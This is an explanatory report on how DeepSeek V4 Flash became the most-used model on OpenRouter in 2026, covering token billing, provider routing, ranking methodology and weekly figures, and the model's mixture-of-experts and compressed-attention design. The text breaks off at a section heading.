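# DeepSeek V4 Flash as the most-used model on OpenRouter in May 2026

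## OpenRouter, DeepSeek and how developers buy AI models

In late May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a low-priced language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, processed more tokens than any other model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models. Tokens are the small units of text in which the industry counts and bills usage. Hy3 preview, from the Chinese internet company Tencent, came second. When the blogger minimaxir (2026) checked the weekly ranking on May 25, the two models had each processed over 50% more tokens than Anthropic's better-known Claude.

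Most people use AI through an app, either free or with a monthly subscription. Developers who build a model into their own software usually connect to it through an application programming interface (API), which sends text to the model and returns its reply. The seller bills them for the amount of text. A developer can open an account with each model's maker or use an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models through one account. DeepSeek sells V4 Flash both ways, and minimaxir found the same prices on each.

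OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* (2026) orders models by the tokens that pass through OpenRouter's API, so a developer who buys directly from DeepSeek adds nothing to V4 Flash's total. The ranking also excludes usage through the coding subscriptions that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, which minimaxir still considered the best bargain for anyone who regularly reaches the usage limits.

### Tokens and the bill

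A token is often a word or part of one, and The Indian Express' *Stripe to buy OpenRouter* describes it as roughly a word fragment. Input tokens are everything the developer's program sends in a request, including instructions, the question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. Output tokens are what the model writes back, including the reasoning it produces before its final answer. Sellers quote separate prices per million input and output tokens, and output usually costs more.

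At its release V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* (2026). Suppose a program sends 20,000 tokens of code and gets a 500-token answer. The input costs $0.0028 and the output $0.00014, so the whole request comes to about three tenths of a cent. (Discounts for repeated input can push the real figure much lower.)

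Input tokens far outnumber output tokens in practice. As minimaxir explains, a language model keeps no memory between calls, so each new message has to include the whole conversation. The effect is strongest with agents, which are programs that call a model many times in a row and let it use tools such as a file editor or a web search. In a hypothetical example, an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 1,000 more, 200 of them written by the model. After 20 calls, the conversation is 30,000 tokens long, but the agent has sent a total of 390,000 input tokens and the model has written only 4,000.

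Real traffic is mostly input. On one day soon after the release, OpenRouter counted 3.74 billion input tokens for V4 Flash and 81.1 million output tokens, a ratio of about 46 to 1. Nearly all of the output was reasoning. minimaxir calculated a similar split of 98% input and 2% output from Hy3 preview's May figures. A ranking by total tokens therefore mostly reflects how much text customers send, including a good deal that they send more than once.

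### The path of one request

A developer first buys credits, which are dollars on deposit with OpenRouter, and then sends a request that names a model. To switch to a competing model, the developer changes only that name. OpenRouter normally chooses the provider, the company whose servers will run the model.

According to its routing guide, OpenRouter by default moves any provider with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds to the back of the line. Among the rest, it favours cheaper providers, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. The providers not chosen serve as fallbacks.

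The guide gives an example of three providers that charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens. The $2 provider has recently had outages, so it isn't considered for the first try. The other two have weights of 1 and 1/9, so the $1 provider gets the first try nine times in ten. If all three were healthy, it would still get about 73% of first tries. A provider that halves its price quadruples its weight, so providers can gain a lot of traffic by undercutting one another.

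Requests that include tools, which agents send often, follow a different default. OpenRouter groups providers by how well they handle tool calls and considers price only within each group. Developers can override either default by fixing the order of providers, capping the price, sorting by speed or refusing any provider that trains on customers' data. They can also let an automatic router choose the model, so a model can gain tokens without any developer asking for it by name.

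The chosen provider runs the model, returns the answer and reports how many tokens it processed. OpenRouter multiplies those counts by the provider's prices and deducts the result from the customer's credits. If a provider fails, OpenRouter sends the request to the next one, and the customer pays only for the attempt that succeeds. OpenRouter adds no markup to the token prices. It makes its money from a 5.5% fee (at least $0.80) on each purchase of credits, so $100 of credits costs $105.50. By default, OpenRouter keeps the time of each request, the model and the token counts, but not the text.

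That fee is a percentage of what customers spend, so OpenRouter earns less per token on cheaper models. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimated for the research firm Sacra that OpenRouter's income per token had fallen by about 60% since March as customers moved to cheaper Chinese models. Higher volume more than made up for the drop. By Sacra's outside estimate, annualized revenue was $140 million in July 2026.

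OpenRouter, which started in early 2023, grew quickly during 2026. On May 28, three days after minimaxir's look at the ranking, OpenRouter (2026) announced a $113 million funding round and reported more than 8 million developers, over 400 models and 25 trillion tokens a week, up from 5 trillion six months earlier. By August 19, when OpenRouter (2026) announced its sale to the payments company Stripe, it had more than 10 million developers and companies and over 10 trillion tokens a day. Neither announcement defines a "developer", so the user counts may include accounts that rarely send anything. In the week to November 22, the total reached 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That is more than eight times the May level, so a token count that ranked first in May would be a much smaller share of the total by late November.

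### Why one model can have many sellers

V4 Flash is an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published its trained parameters for anyone to download. Fortune (2026) calls parameters the "tunable knobs" of a neural network. A company with the parameters and enough suitable chips can run the model and sell access to it. On May 25, OpenRouter listed 13 providers for V4 Flash, including DeepSeek. A closed model runs only where its owner allows. OpenRouter's routing guide, for instance, uses the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with two providers, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud.

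The 13 providers all sold the same model, so they competed on price, speed, reliability and how they handled customers' data. minimaxir pointed out that some customers may be unwilling or legally unable to send their data to a company in China. According to its OpenRouter entry, DeepSeek also trains on prompts, and OpenRouter doesn't route requests to providers that do so unless the customer allows it. Customers who don't want to send data to DeepSeek can still use V4 Flash through the other 12 providers.

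The same model can perform differently depending on who hosts it. Some hosts store the parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory, which is known as quantization, and OpenRouter warns that more heavily quantized versions can perform worse than the same model hosted elsewhere. OpenRouter's rankings combine a model's tokens from all hosts, regardless of hosting quality.

Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee that many companies will sell access to it, as the runner-up, Hy3 preview, showed. Tencent (2026) launched this open-weight model on April 24, the same day as V4. It has 295 billion parameters and can process up to 256,000 tokens of text at a time. Tencent offered it free on OpenRouter for the first two weeks, and by late May customers were paying for it.

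Yet Hy3 preview had only one provider, the Singapore-based SiliconFlow. minimaxir suspected that the licence had deterred other hosts, because Tencent had released the weights under its own community agreement, which minimaxir called very restrictive. That seems plausible, but one model is weak evidence, and hosts may have expected more demand for DeepSeek's model. Tencent (2026) later released the full version of Hy3 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use, and said it would bring the model to more outside platforms. DeepSeek's V4 Flash line kept gaining hosts, and by the start of December more than 40 providers offered a later version, V4.1 Flash 1017, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*.

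### DeepSeek and the V4 release

DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, became famous outside China in early 2025 with R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. R1's launch wiped roughly $1 trillion off Western AI stocks, according to Doolpa's *DeepSeek V4 Preview Released* (2026). V4 followed about 15 months later. In *DeepSeek-V4*, weijinresearch (2026) took the contrast between the two launches as a sign that the Chinese and American AI industries had drifted apart. Fortune reported that shares in two of DeepSeek's competitors fell more than 9% when V4 launched.

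DeepSeek was famous, but it did not stay near the top of OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share* (2026), a study of the marketplace's own request logs, put the company's share at just under 10% of all tokens at the start of 2026 and at 5% in February and March. Its model at the time was V3.2, released in December 2025. OpenRouter explains that agents began to use tokens at an unprecedented rate in those months and that their traffic went to a few other makers. DeepSeek lost share to both closed models and other open ones. Total traffic was growing so quickly that developers may not have sent DeepSeek fewer tokens than before, but most of the new traffic went to other companies.

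On April 24, 2026, DeepSeek released two V4 preview models, the smaller V4 Flash and the larger V4 Pro (DeepSeek, 2026). Both are mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only a few of their many sub-networks, so each model has a total parameter count and a smaller count of parameters used per token.

| | V4 Flash | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
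| Parameters active per token | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Context length | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Training text | 32 trillion tokens | 33 trillion tokens |
| Download size | 160 GB | 865 GB |
| Licence | MIT | MIT |

Context length is the most text a model can take into account at once. A million tokens is enough for several long novels, or for an agent's conversation after hundreds of steps. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek (2026) applies to both the weights and the code, lets anyone use, change and sell the material. The same document lists Flash at 285 billion parameters, presumably because of rounding. The download sizes come from *DeepSeek V4* by the blogger Simon Willison (2026), who thought Pro was the largest open-weight model yet. A company that hosts Flash instead of Pro needs less than a fifth of the storage and uses about a quarter as many active parameters for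 each token.

DeepSeek's announcement presented Flash as the fast, economical choice, with reasoning close to Pro's and equal performance on simple agent tasks. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives a more qualified comparison. Flash scores lower on knowledge tests, which the report attributes to its smaller size. It achieves comparable reasoning results when given a larger token budget, and it matches Pro on several agent benchmarks but trails on the harder ones. Users can set how much either model reasons, from none to a maximum mode. Reasoning tokens count as output, so customers who use more of them to close the gap with Pro pay for the extra tokens.

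DeepSeek moved its direct customers to V4 Flash at release by using it to serve requests to two older model names, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner, until the names' scheduled retirement on July 24. On OpenRouter, V3.2 remained available, so users could choose whether to switch. Agent traffic moved to V4 Flash within weeks, while people who used DeepSeek's models by hand mostly stayed with V3.2 through the end of May.

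## The late May 2026 ranking and how it is counted

In the week from Monday, May 18 to Sunday, May 24, V4 Flash processed 3.43 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and Hy3 preview 3.07 trillion, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek詞元使用量冠全球 陸Token整體用量連四周超美* (2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site. V4 Flash's total was up 66% from the previous week, 12% higher than Hy3 preview's, and roughly an eighth of OpenRouter's 28.9 trillion tokens. This was V4 Flash's first full week at the top, and it stayed there for seven weeks.

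Other articles from the same month give different totals, put Hy3 preview first, or date DeepSeek's lead to mid-May. Nearly all of them are compatible once you account for what OpenRouter counts and over which days.

### What OpenRouter adds up

According to its *AI Model Rankings* page, OpenRouter counts the tokens in customers' requests to each model and in the model's replies. It totals them for each day in Coordinated Universal Time, and the weekly figure is the sum of the last seven complete days. Someone who opens the page on a Thursday therefore sees the total from the previous Thursday through Wednesday, while journalists mostly report calendar weeks. OpenRouter leaves out requests that a customer or an app has chosen to keep private.

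OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models*, the documentation for the ranking's data, defines the total as prompt tokens plus completion tokens. It mentions no deduction for cache hits, which are input that repeats the start of an earlier request and is billed at a lower rate. Repeated input presumably counts in full each time, so an agent that sends the same instructions in 20 calls adds them to its model's total 20 times.

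OpenRouter lists free and paid versions of a model separately, and does the same for versions with different release dates. These rules are from the September page, but the May lists already followed the same practice, with a separate entry for "Hy3 preview (free)". V4 Flash also had a free version in May, according to a developer's post from about May 16, *I was wrong about Hy3 and other things I learned this week*. Under OpenRouter's rule, the 3.43 trillion would not include that version's tokens.

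Token counts are also not fully comparable between models, because OpenRouter uses the counts that each provider reports, and models divide text into tokens differently. According to the same developer's post, Claude Opus 4.7 uses up to 35% more tokens than Opus 4.6 for identical text, so a customer who switched to the newer model could be counted as using about a third more tokens while sending the same text. A difference of this kind could account for V4 Flash's 12% lead over Hy3 preview.

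OpenRouter warns that the ranking does not measure quality and that token volume is not a count of requests, users or spending. Its charts also use different units. By October, OpenRouter was ranking models by tokens but calculating the market shares of the companies behind them from request counts.

### How V4 Flash reached first place

In early April, the most-used model was MiMo-V2-Pro from the phone maker Xiaomi, with 4.65 trillion tokens a week, according to the agency Digital Applied (2026). V4 Flash reached first place in May with fewer weekly tokens than that, and did not pass 4.65 trillion until the third week of June. Part of MiMo-V2-Pro's total may have come from a free offer. An independent chart of OpenRouter's data, *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share*, excludes the model's usage from March 18 to April 2 under a rule for free models.

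National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), a Chinese newspaper, calculates weekly totals, Monday to Sunday, from OpenRouter's data, and other outlets repeat them. The table covers V4 Flash and Hy3 preview during the weeks in which they changed places. Figures marked "about" are calculated from a later total and its published growth rate.

| Week | V4 Flash (trillion tokens) | Hy3 preview (trillion tokens) | First place |
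|---|---|---|---|
| April 27–May 3 | 0.70 | 3.03 (free) | Hy3 preview (free) |
| May 4–10 | in the top ten | 2.68 (free), about 0.85 (paid) | Hy3 preview (free) |
| May 11–17 | about 2.07 | about 2.65 | Hy3 preview |
| May 18–24 | 3.43 | 3.07 | V4 Flash |
| May 25–31 | about 3.10 | about 3.03 | V4 Flash |
| June 1–7 | 3.69 | 2.94 | V4 Flash |
| June 8–14 | 4.41 | 4.14 | V4 Flash |
| June 15–21 | 4.94 | 3.63 | V4 Flash |

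V4 Flash entered the list in ninth place in its first full week after release, according to *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量再超美國，騰訊混元Hy3 preview登頂* from the Hong Kong news service 經濟通. Tencent's Hy3 preview, which was then free, had more than four times as many tokens. A week later DeepSeek had three models in the top ten. All DeepSeek's models together processed 2.99 trillion tokens, according to 陳 in *單週狂飆7.5%！全球AI大模型調用量連三週走漲 騰訊這款模型蟬聯冠軍 中國規模是美國2.11倍*. Hy3 preview, still free, processed fewer tokens than that but ranked first because DeepSeek's total was split among several entries.

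On May 22, OpenRouter announced on X that V4 Flash had reached the top of the weekly ranking (OpenRouter, *DeepSeek V4 Flash has topped the weekly leaderboard*, 2026). Hy3 preview had led the calendar week that ended on May 17, so V4 Flash must have overtaken it on the rolling seven-day count between May 18 and May 22.

V4 Flash's lead over Hy3 preview shrank to roughly 2% in the last week of May. V4 Flash's total fell by about 10% while Hy3 preview's hardly changed, even though overall traffic on OpenRouter was still growing. These figures are calculated from the June 1–7 totals and growth rates that the newspaper's reporter 宋 (2026) published in *中国AI大模型调用量连续6周领跑！全球前5中占4席，DeepSeek稳居第1；Claude跌出前5*. V4 Flash widened its lead over Hy3 preview in June, but MiniMax M3, a model from another Chinese company, reached 4.32 trillion tokens in the week of June 8–14, only 2% less than V4 Flash, according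 to 每日经济新闻's *18.42万亿Token，中国AI大模型周调用量连续七周领跑* (2026).

### Why reports from May disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from windows that end on different days. A second developer's post, from about May 23, listed 3.29 trillion tokens for V4 Flash and 3.01 trillion for Hy3 preview, both slightly below the totals for May 18–24. It also listed V4 Flash's weekly growth as 99% instead of 66%. The May 16 post had listed 1.65 trillion tokens for V4 Flash, almost exactly half as many. Both posts probably used OpenRouter's rolling total a day or two before the calendar week ended. V4 Flash was growing so quickly that this was enough to account for the difference between the two growth rates.

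The 3.43 trillion figure also appears in Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026), in an AI-generated digest that dates it to the last week of May. Caixin published the article on May 25, at the start of that week. The figure matches the previous week's total, and V4 Flash's total for the last week of May was closer to 3.1 trillion.

The blogger who found V4 Flash and Hy3 preview ahead of Claude on May 25 was probably looking at the same week as the newspaper, since the last seven complete days were May 18 to May 24. Anthropic had several Claude models on OpenRouter, each listed separately, so the blogger was presumably comparing against the highest-placed Claude model and not all of Anthropic's traffic.

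Headlines that ranked Hy3 preview first were correct for their dates. National Business Daily ran one on May 18 about the week of May 11–17. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】騰訊混元Hy3 preview上線兩周Token調用增長逾10倍* (2026) reports that Tencent announced a seven-day total of 3.66 trillion tokens for the model in early May. That is well above the free version's total in either of the nearest calendar weeks, probably because Tencent's seven days overlapped both weeks and included the peak.

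OpenRouter wrote in its study of DeepSeek's traffic that DeepSeek "has been the top model on OpenRouter since mid-May". That date fits the company much better than V4 Flash, for which it would be a few days early. 宋 reported that in the week of June 1–7, V4 Flash was first for the third week running, while DeepSeek's models taken together were first for the fourth. DeepSeek had therefore led among companies since the week of May 11, when Hy3 preview was still the most-used single model.

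The same problem came up in June, when the Korean news site DigitalToday reported 4.63 trillion tokens for V4 Flash, which falls between the newspaper's totals for two consecutive calendar weeks.

### Free periods, single apps and large customers

A model's rank can change even when few developers have changed their minds about it, most obviously when the model is free. Hy3 preview was free until May 8. Two weeks before the May 16 post, its author had dismissed the model as a marketing stunt. When the paid version then took first place with 2.76 trillion tokens, up 153,299% in a week, the author withdrew that judgment and concluded that the real test of a model was whether people kept using it after the free period ended.

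The growth rate is enormous mostly because of the counting rules. The paid version had its own entry, which started from almost nothing when the free one closed. Together, the two versions of Hy3 preview processed about 3.5 trillion tokens on May 4–10 and 2.65 trillion the following week, when customers had to pay. The model thus lost about a quarter of its traffic but stayed in first place, which supports the author's change of mind.

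Tencent repeated the offer in July, with a larger effect on V4 Flash's rank. The full version of Hy3 came out on July 6 and was free for a limited time. In the week of July 6–12, it processed 6.13 trillion tokens and ended V4 Flash's seven weeks at the top, according to *连续七周增长！中国大模型周调用量达27.58万亿Token，是美国的四倍以上* (宋, 2026). V4 Flash dropped to third, behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, although its traffic fell by only 2%, to 5.22 trillion tokens.

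The free version of Hy3 led for a second week and then left OpenRouter. Its total fell by 85% to 1.76 trillion tokens in the week of July 20–26, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸AI模型使用熱度稱冠全球 小米MiMo-V2.5最受青睞*, so it must have been almost 12 trillion the week before. The paid version had 3.94 trillion. Together, the two versions lost about half their traffic in a week, a much steeper drop than in May. The free offer may still have been worthwhile for Tencent, because paid Hy3 was at about 5 trillion tokens in early August, up from 3.63 trillion for the paid preview in mid-June.

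Price cuts can have similarly short-lived effects. 宋 reported that another Xiaomi model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, grew by 321% in the last week of May after a large price cut and reached eighth place. It was no longer on the list a week later.

An app can also move a model up the ranking by making it the default. The blogger's example was Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which rose quickly in September 2025 when Kilo Code, a popular coding agent, offered it for free. Users of such an app may never have compared the model with any other.

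The blogger suspected something comparable behind Hy3 preview because the usual explanations did not fit well. Few people were discussing the model online. In informal tests it was about as good as other Chinese models and clearly behind Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its listed price was lower than V4 Flash's, but V4 Flash from DeepSeek's own servers was cheaper after accounting for cache hits. The five largest apps using Hy3 preview made up less than 1% of its activity, so a well-known app changing its default model could not explain its rank. Its traffic had also been steady since May 8. The blogger guessed that one large app unconnected to Tencent was using it to process data, and not only for coding.

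This guess is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. OpenRouter lists only the apps that opt in to usage tracking, so the low percentage could reflect either one huge unlisted customer or thousands of small ones. If the guess is right, Hy3 preview ranked second largely because of one company's decision, and V4 Flash was far more than 12% ahead among everyone else.

V4 Flash's total could also include use by large customers. But OpenRouter found that hobbyists, AI companies and large organizations had all increased their use of DeepSeek's models by early June, so it is unlikely that a single customer caused the rise.

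A customer would not have needed to be very large to change the order. V4 Flash led Hy3 preview by 0.36 trillion tokens in the week of May 18–24. Hy3 preview cost $0.066 per million input tokens and $0.26 per million output tokens, and about 98% of its traffic was input, so another 0.36 trillion tokens would have cost around $25,000 before any discount for cache hits. In the last week of May, about $5,000 of extra use would have put Hy3 preview back in first place. The gap between these two models and the rest was much harder to close, so their places in the top two were more secure than the order between them.

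### From July to November

After Hy3's free version closed, MiMo-V2.5 took first place with 10.5 trillion tokens in the week of July 20–26, and V4 Flash was second with 6.37 trillion. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 Flash tops OpenRouter weekly ranking with 7.22 trillion tokens* (2026) reports that V4 Flash returned to the top the next week, from July 27 to August 2. Its 13% growth would not have been enough if MiMo-V2.5 had kept its traffic. By August 5, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 was down 52% to 5.1 trillion tokens, according to the Chinese news site 界面新闻's *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一*.

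TechNode also reported that OpenCode, an open-source coding project with its own platform, processed 8 trillion tokens with V4 Flash on August 1. That is more in a day than OpenRouter counted for the model in the whole week. Free trials made up 5 trillion of those tokens, and developers paid for the other 3 trillion.

DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Flash on July 31, which split the model's traffic between two versions. On August 5 the April version, now labelled V4 Flash 0423, ranked first with 6.92 trillion tokens, and V4 Flash 0731 ranked fourth with 3.45 trillion. Together they had about twice as many tokens as MiMo-V2.5, which ranked second.

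In September, the split affected who came first. Tencent's next model, Hy4 preview, led the week of August 31–September 6, according to 东方财富网's *中国AI大模型调用量连续十九周领跑* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site. DeepSeek then released V4.1 Flash on September 10. In the seven days to September 15, OpenRouter had these models at the top:

| Rank | Model | Trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 17.4 |
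| 2 | Hy4 preview (Tencent) | 13.6 |
| 3 | V4 Flash 0731 (DeepSeek) | 11.5 |
| 4 | GLM 5.3 Flash (Z.ai) | 11.4 |
| 5 | V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 8.02 |
| 6 | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 7.96 |
| 7 | V4 Flash 0423 (DeepSeek) | 4.32 |

The three DeepSeek entries total 23.8 trillion tokens, well ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna. DeepSeek's Flash line therefore ranked first that week if its versions count as one model, and third if they are counted separately. Separate entries are useful for choosing a version, because versions can differ in price and ability, but less useful for following a product over several months.

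V4.1 Flash soon ranked first even without counting the older versions' tokens. It processed 41 trillion tokens in the week of October 5–11, more than three times as many as second-placed GLM 5.3 Flash, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. On October 17, DeepSeek released an update, V4.1 Flash 1017, which again had its own entry. The update ranked first in its first full week, October 19–25, with 33.6 trillion tokens and growth of 801%, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*.

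OpenRouter's own page, apparently from one day later, listed the same model at 35.4 trillion tokens but showed growth of only 382%. The rolling week had moved forward a day, so the earlier comparison period included three days of the new model's traffic instead of two. Over the same seven days, usage of the September version of V4.1 Flash fell by 41% to 17.4 trillion tokens, probably largely because customers were moving to the update.

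By then the April version of V4 Flash had left the weekly top ten, but many customers were still using it. OpenRouter also sorts requests by length, and in the week that began on October 19 the April version handled 225 million requests of roughly 10,000 tokens, compared with 215 million for V4.1 Flash 1017. The newer model was far ahead in total tokens that week.

In the week of November 23–29, V4.1 Flash 1017 ranked first for the sixth week in a row with 100 trillion tokens, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高*. That was 29 times V4 Flash's total in the week of May 18–24, and about 40% of the 252 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. Tencent's Hy4 flash was second with 26.6 trillion, and the September version of V4.1 Flash was third with 13.5 trillion. The gap between first and second place was more than 73 trillion tokens, compared with 0.36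 trillion in May.

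## How V4 Flash is built to be cheap to run

Serving a language model takes chip time for every token and chip memory for every open conversation. DeepSeek estimates that, at a context of one million tokens, V4 Flash needs 10% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 7% as much KV cache, the stored intermediate results that let a model continue a text without reprocessing everything before it. V4 Pro, a larger model that uses the same methods, needs 27% as much arithmetic and 10% as much cache as V3.2.

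These are the developer's estimates for the longest text the model accepts, and the reduction in computation is smaller for short texts. Part of the reduction comes from using fewer parameters per token, which helps at any length. The rest comes from a new form of attention, which helps more as the text gets longer.

### Mixture of experts

V4 Flash passes each token through 43 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier in the text, and then a few small networks, the experts, process the result. A layer has 257 experts. One shared expert processes every token. The layer rates how well each of the other 256 suits the token and runs only the best six. (The first three layers skip the rating and pick experts by a fixed rule that depends on the token.)

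Going by the dimensions in DeepSeek's paper, each expert has about 25 million parameters. Together, the experts hold about 278 billion of the model's 284 billion parameters, but each token uses only 7.6 billion expert parameters. Attention and the other parts that every token uses bring the active total to 13 billion. V3.2 used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. On very short texts, where computation is roughly proportional to active parameters, V4 Flash should need about 35% as much computation as V3.2.

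The inactive parameters still have to sit in chip memory, because the next token may need different experts. Providers make this worthwhile by processing many customers' tokens together. At each step the chips fetch the selected experts' parameters from memory, and a single fetch of an expert's parameters is enough for all the tokens that use it. If tokens spread evenly over the experts, 64 simultaneous requests would use about 200 of a layer's 256 routed experts, and each expert would process only about two tokens. With 4,096 tokens, each expert would process 96. A provider with a lot of traffic can therefore run V4 Flash more cheaply per token than one with little.

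*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (Huang, 2026) measured this effect on four AMD MI250 accelerators, an older design with no native support for the 4-bit numbers in which V4 Flash stores its experts. The machine generated 89 tokens a second for a single request and a total of 1,327 for 64 requests at once, about 15 times the output from the same hardware. Each customer would have waited longer for an answer, however.

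### Why long texts are expensive

In ordinary attention, the model calculates three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value. To process a new token, it compares that token's query with the key of every earlier token. It then averages the earlier tokens' values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query better.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the server saves them in the KV cache, but it has to read them again for each new token. Each layer compares the new token with all the earlier ones. The millionth token therefore needs about a million comparisons per layer, and doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the total. The cache also grows with the text, taking up memory that could have held other customers' conversations.

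V3.2 already avoided part of this work by using an indexer, a small scoring step that took little compute and selected 2,048 earlier tokens for the main attention to read. But V3.2 kept a separate cache entry for every token, and the indexer had to score all of them. V4 Flash merges tokens into fewer entries before scoring or reading them.

### Compressed Sparse Attention

About half of V4 Flash's layers use Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA), which has three steps.

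The layer first compresses the text into one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a weighted average of eight tokens, its own four and the four before them, so information near a boundary can end up in two neighbouring entries. The model calculates the weights from the tokens themselves, so an informative token can count for more than a comma. An entry consists of 512 numbers that serve as both key and value, which takes half the space of storing the two separately.

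Next, the indexer scores every compressed entry for its relevance to the current token. For this it uses a second, smaller set of compressed keys with 128 numbers each. DeepSeek gives the score as:

I(t, s) = Σₕ w(t, h) × ReLU( q(t, h) · K(s) )

Here t is the current token, s is a compressed entry, and I(t, s) is the entry's score. The indexer has 64 heads, numbered by h, which score entries in parallel and can each detect something different. q(t, h) is head h's query for the current token, and K(s) is the small key of entry s. The dot between them multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives a high total when they match. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, so a poor match in one head cannot cancel a good match in another. w(t, h) is the weight of head h for this token, and Σₕ adds up the results from all 64 heads.

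Suppose there were only two heads, with weights of 0.5 and 0.8, and an entry matched them at 3 and −2. The second match would count as zero, so the entry's score would be 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

Finally, the layer keeps the 512 highest-scoring entries, and the main attention reads only those. Each entry stands for four tokens, so the 512 cover about as much text as the 2,048 tokens V3.2 selected, with a quarter as many entries to read.

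### Heavily Compressed Attention and the sliding window

CSA can miss relevant text if the indexer gives its entry a low score. CSA layers alternate with layers that use Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA), which merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. HCA needs no indexer and covers the whole text, but only as a coarse summary.

Neither method works well for the most recent text. A token can read only completed entries, so in an HCA layer the first 127 tokens of a conversation would have nothing to read. Recent words also tend to matter most for predicting the next one. All 43 layers therefore include a sliding window that reads the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, and the first two layers use only this window. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), which used V4 Flash in its experiments, lists 21 layers with an indexer and 20 with the 128-to-1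 cache.

For a context of one million tokens, this gives:

| | CSA | HCA | Window only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in V4 Flash | 21 | 20 | 2 |
| Tokens per compressed entry | 4 | 128 | none compressed |
| Compressed entries per layer | 250,000 | about 7,800 | 0 |
| Compressed entries read per new token | 512 | about 7,800 | 0 |
| Recent tokens read uncompressed | 128 | 128 | 128 |

Across all layers, the main attention reads about 172,000 entries for each new token. Ordinary attention in 43 layers would read 43 million, or 250 times as many. The HCA layers account for more than 90% of the 172,000 because the CSA layers read so few.

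### Where the savings come from

The indexer is the part of the design that still needs a lot of computation on long texts. In each CSA layer, it scores all 250,000 entries for every new token. By a rough count from the published settings, that takes 43 billion multiplications across the model, over three times the 13 billion that a token needs for the active parameters. At 10,000 tokens, the indexer needs only about 0.4 billion. *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (Fu, Wang and Li, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of indexers that scan the whole text.

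DeepSeek reduces the problem by doing the indexer's arithmetic with 4-bit numbers, which suitable chips process faster. Picking the top 512 also takes time. LMSYS, the group behind the open-source serving software SGLang, found that a simple method could take more than 100 microseconds at a million tokens, longer than either the scoring or the attention. According to its *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026), a specialised routine cut this to about 15 microseconds for small batches.

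Tests outside DeepSeek support the claim that long texts add little cost. LMSYS found that output speed fell by less than 10% as the context grew from 4,000 to 900,000 tokens. In Huang's tests, the machine processed input only 4% more slowly as requests grew from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The LMSYS result probably overstates the design's advantage somewhat, because it appears to be for one request at a time. Chips handling a single request spend much of their time fetching parameters, which leaves spare capacity for the indexer's arithmetic. A provider with many long requests can share the fetching among them, but has to run the indexer separately for each.

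The KV cache figures are easier to check. The team behind vLLM, another open-source program for serving models, calculated from the dimensions of the larger V4 Pro that a million-token conversation needs 9.62 GiB of cache at 16-bit precision. A V3.2-style model with the same number of layers would need 83.9 GiB. (A GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte.) The same calculation for V4 Flash's layers gives 6.7 GiB, and lower-precision storage roughly halves that.

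*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a later DeepSeek paper, leads to a similar figure. It reports that V4.1 Flash's cache takes 890 bytes per token, roughly a quarter of V4 Flash's, so V4 Flash must need around 3,500 bytes per token, or 3.5 GB for a million tokens. If that is 7% of what V3.2 needed, a provider can keep about 14 full-length conversations in the memory that one used to occupy.

Few requests are anywhere near that long, and many of V4 Flash's requests on OpenRouter were only about 10,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, much of the reduction in arithmetic comes from having fewer active parameters, so V4 Flash's advantage over V3.2 is smaller than the 10% figure implies. The percentage reduction in cache size should shrink less, because compression starts with the first few tokens and only the sliding window has a fixed size. But memory is less of a constraint at this length, since a 10,000-token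 conversation needs only about 35 MB of compressed cache.

Because the model reads only a few CSA entries at each step, a provider can also keep the rest in cheaper memory. LMSYS moved idle entries to the server's ordinary memory and brought them back to the chip when the indexer selected them. This raised throughput by up to three times in a test of V4 Flash with 200,000-token inputs.

### Low precision and the fused expert kernel

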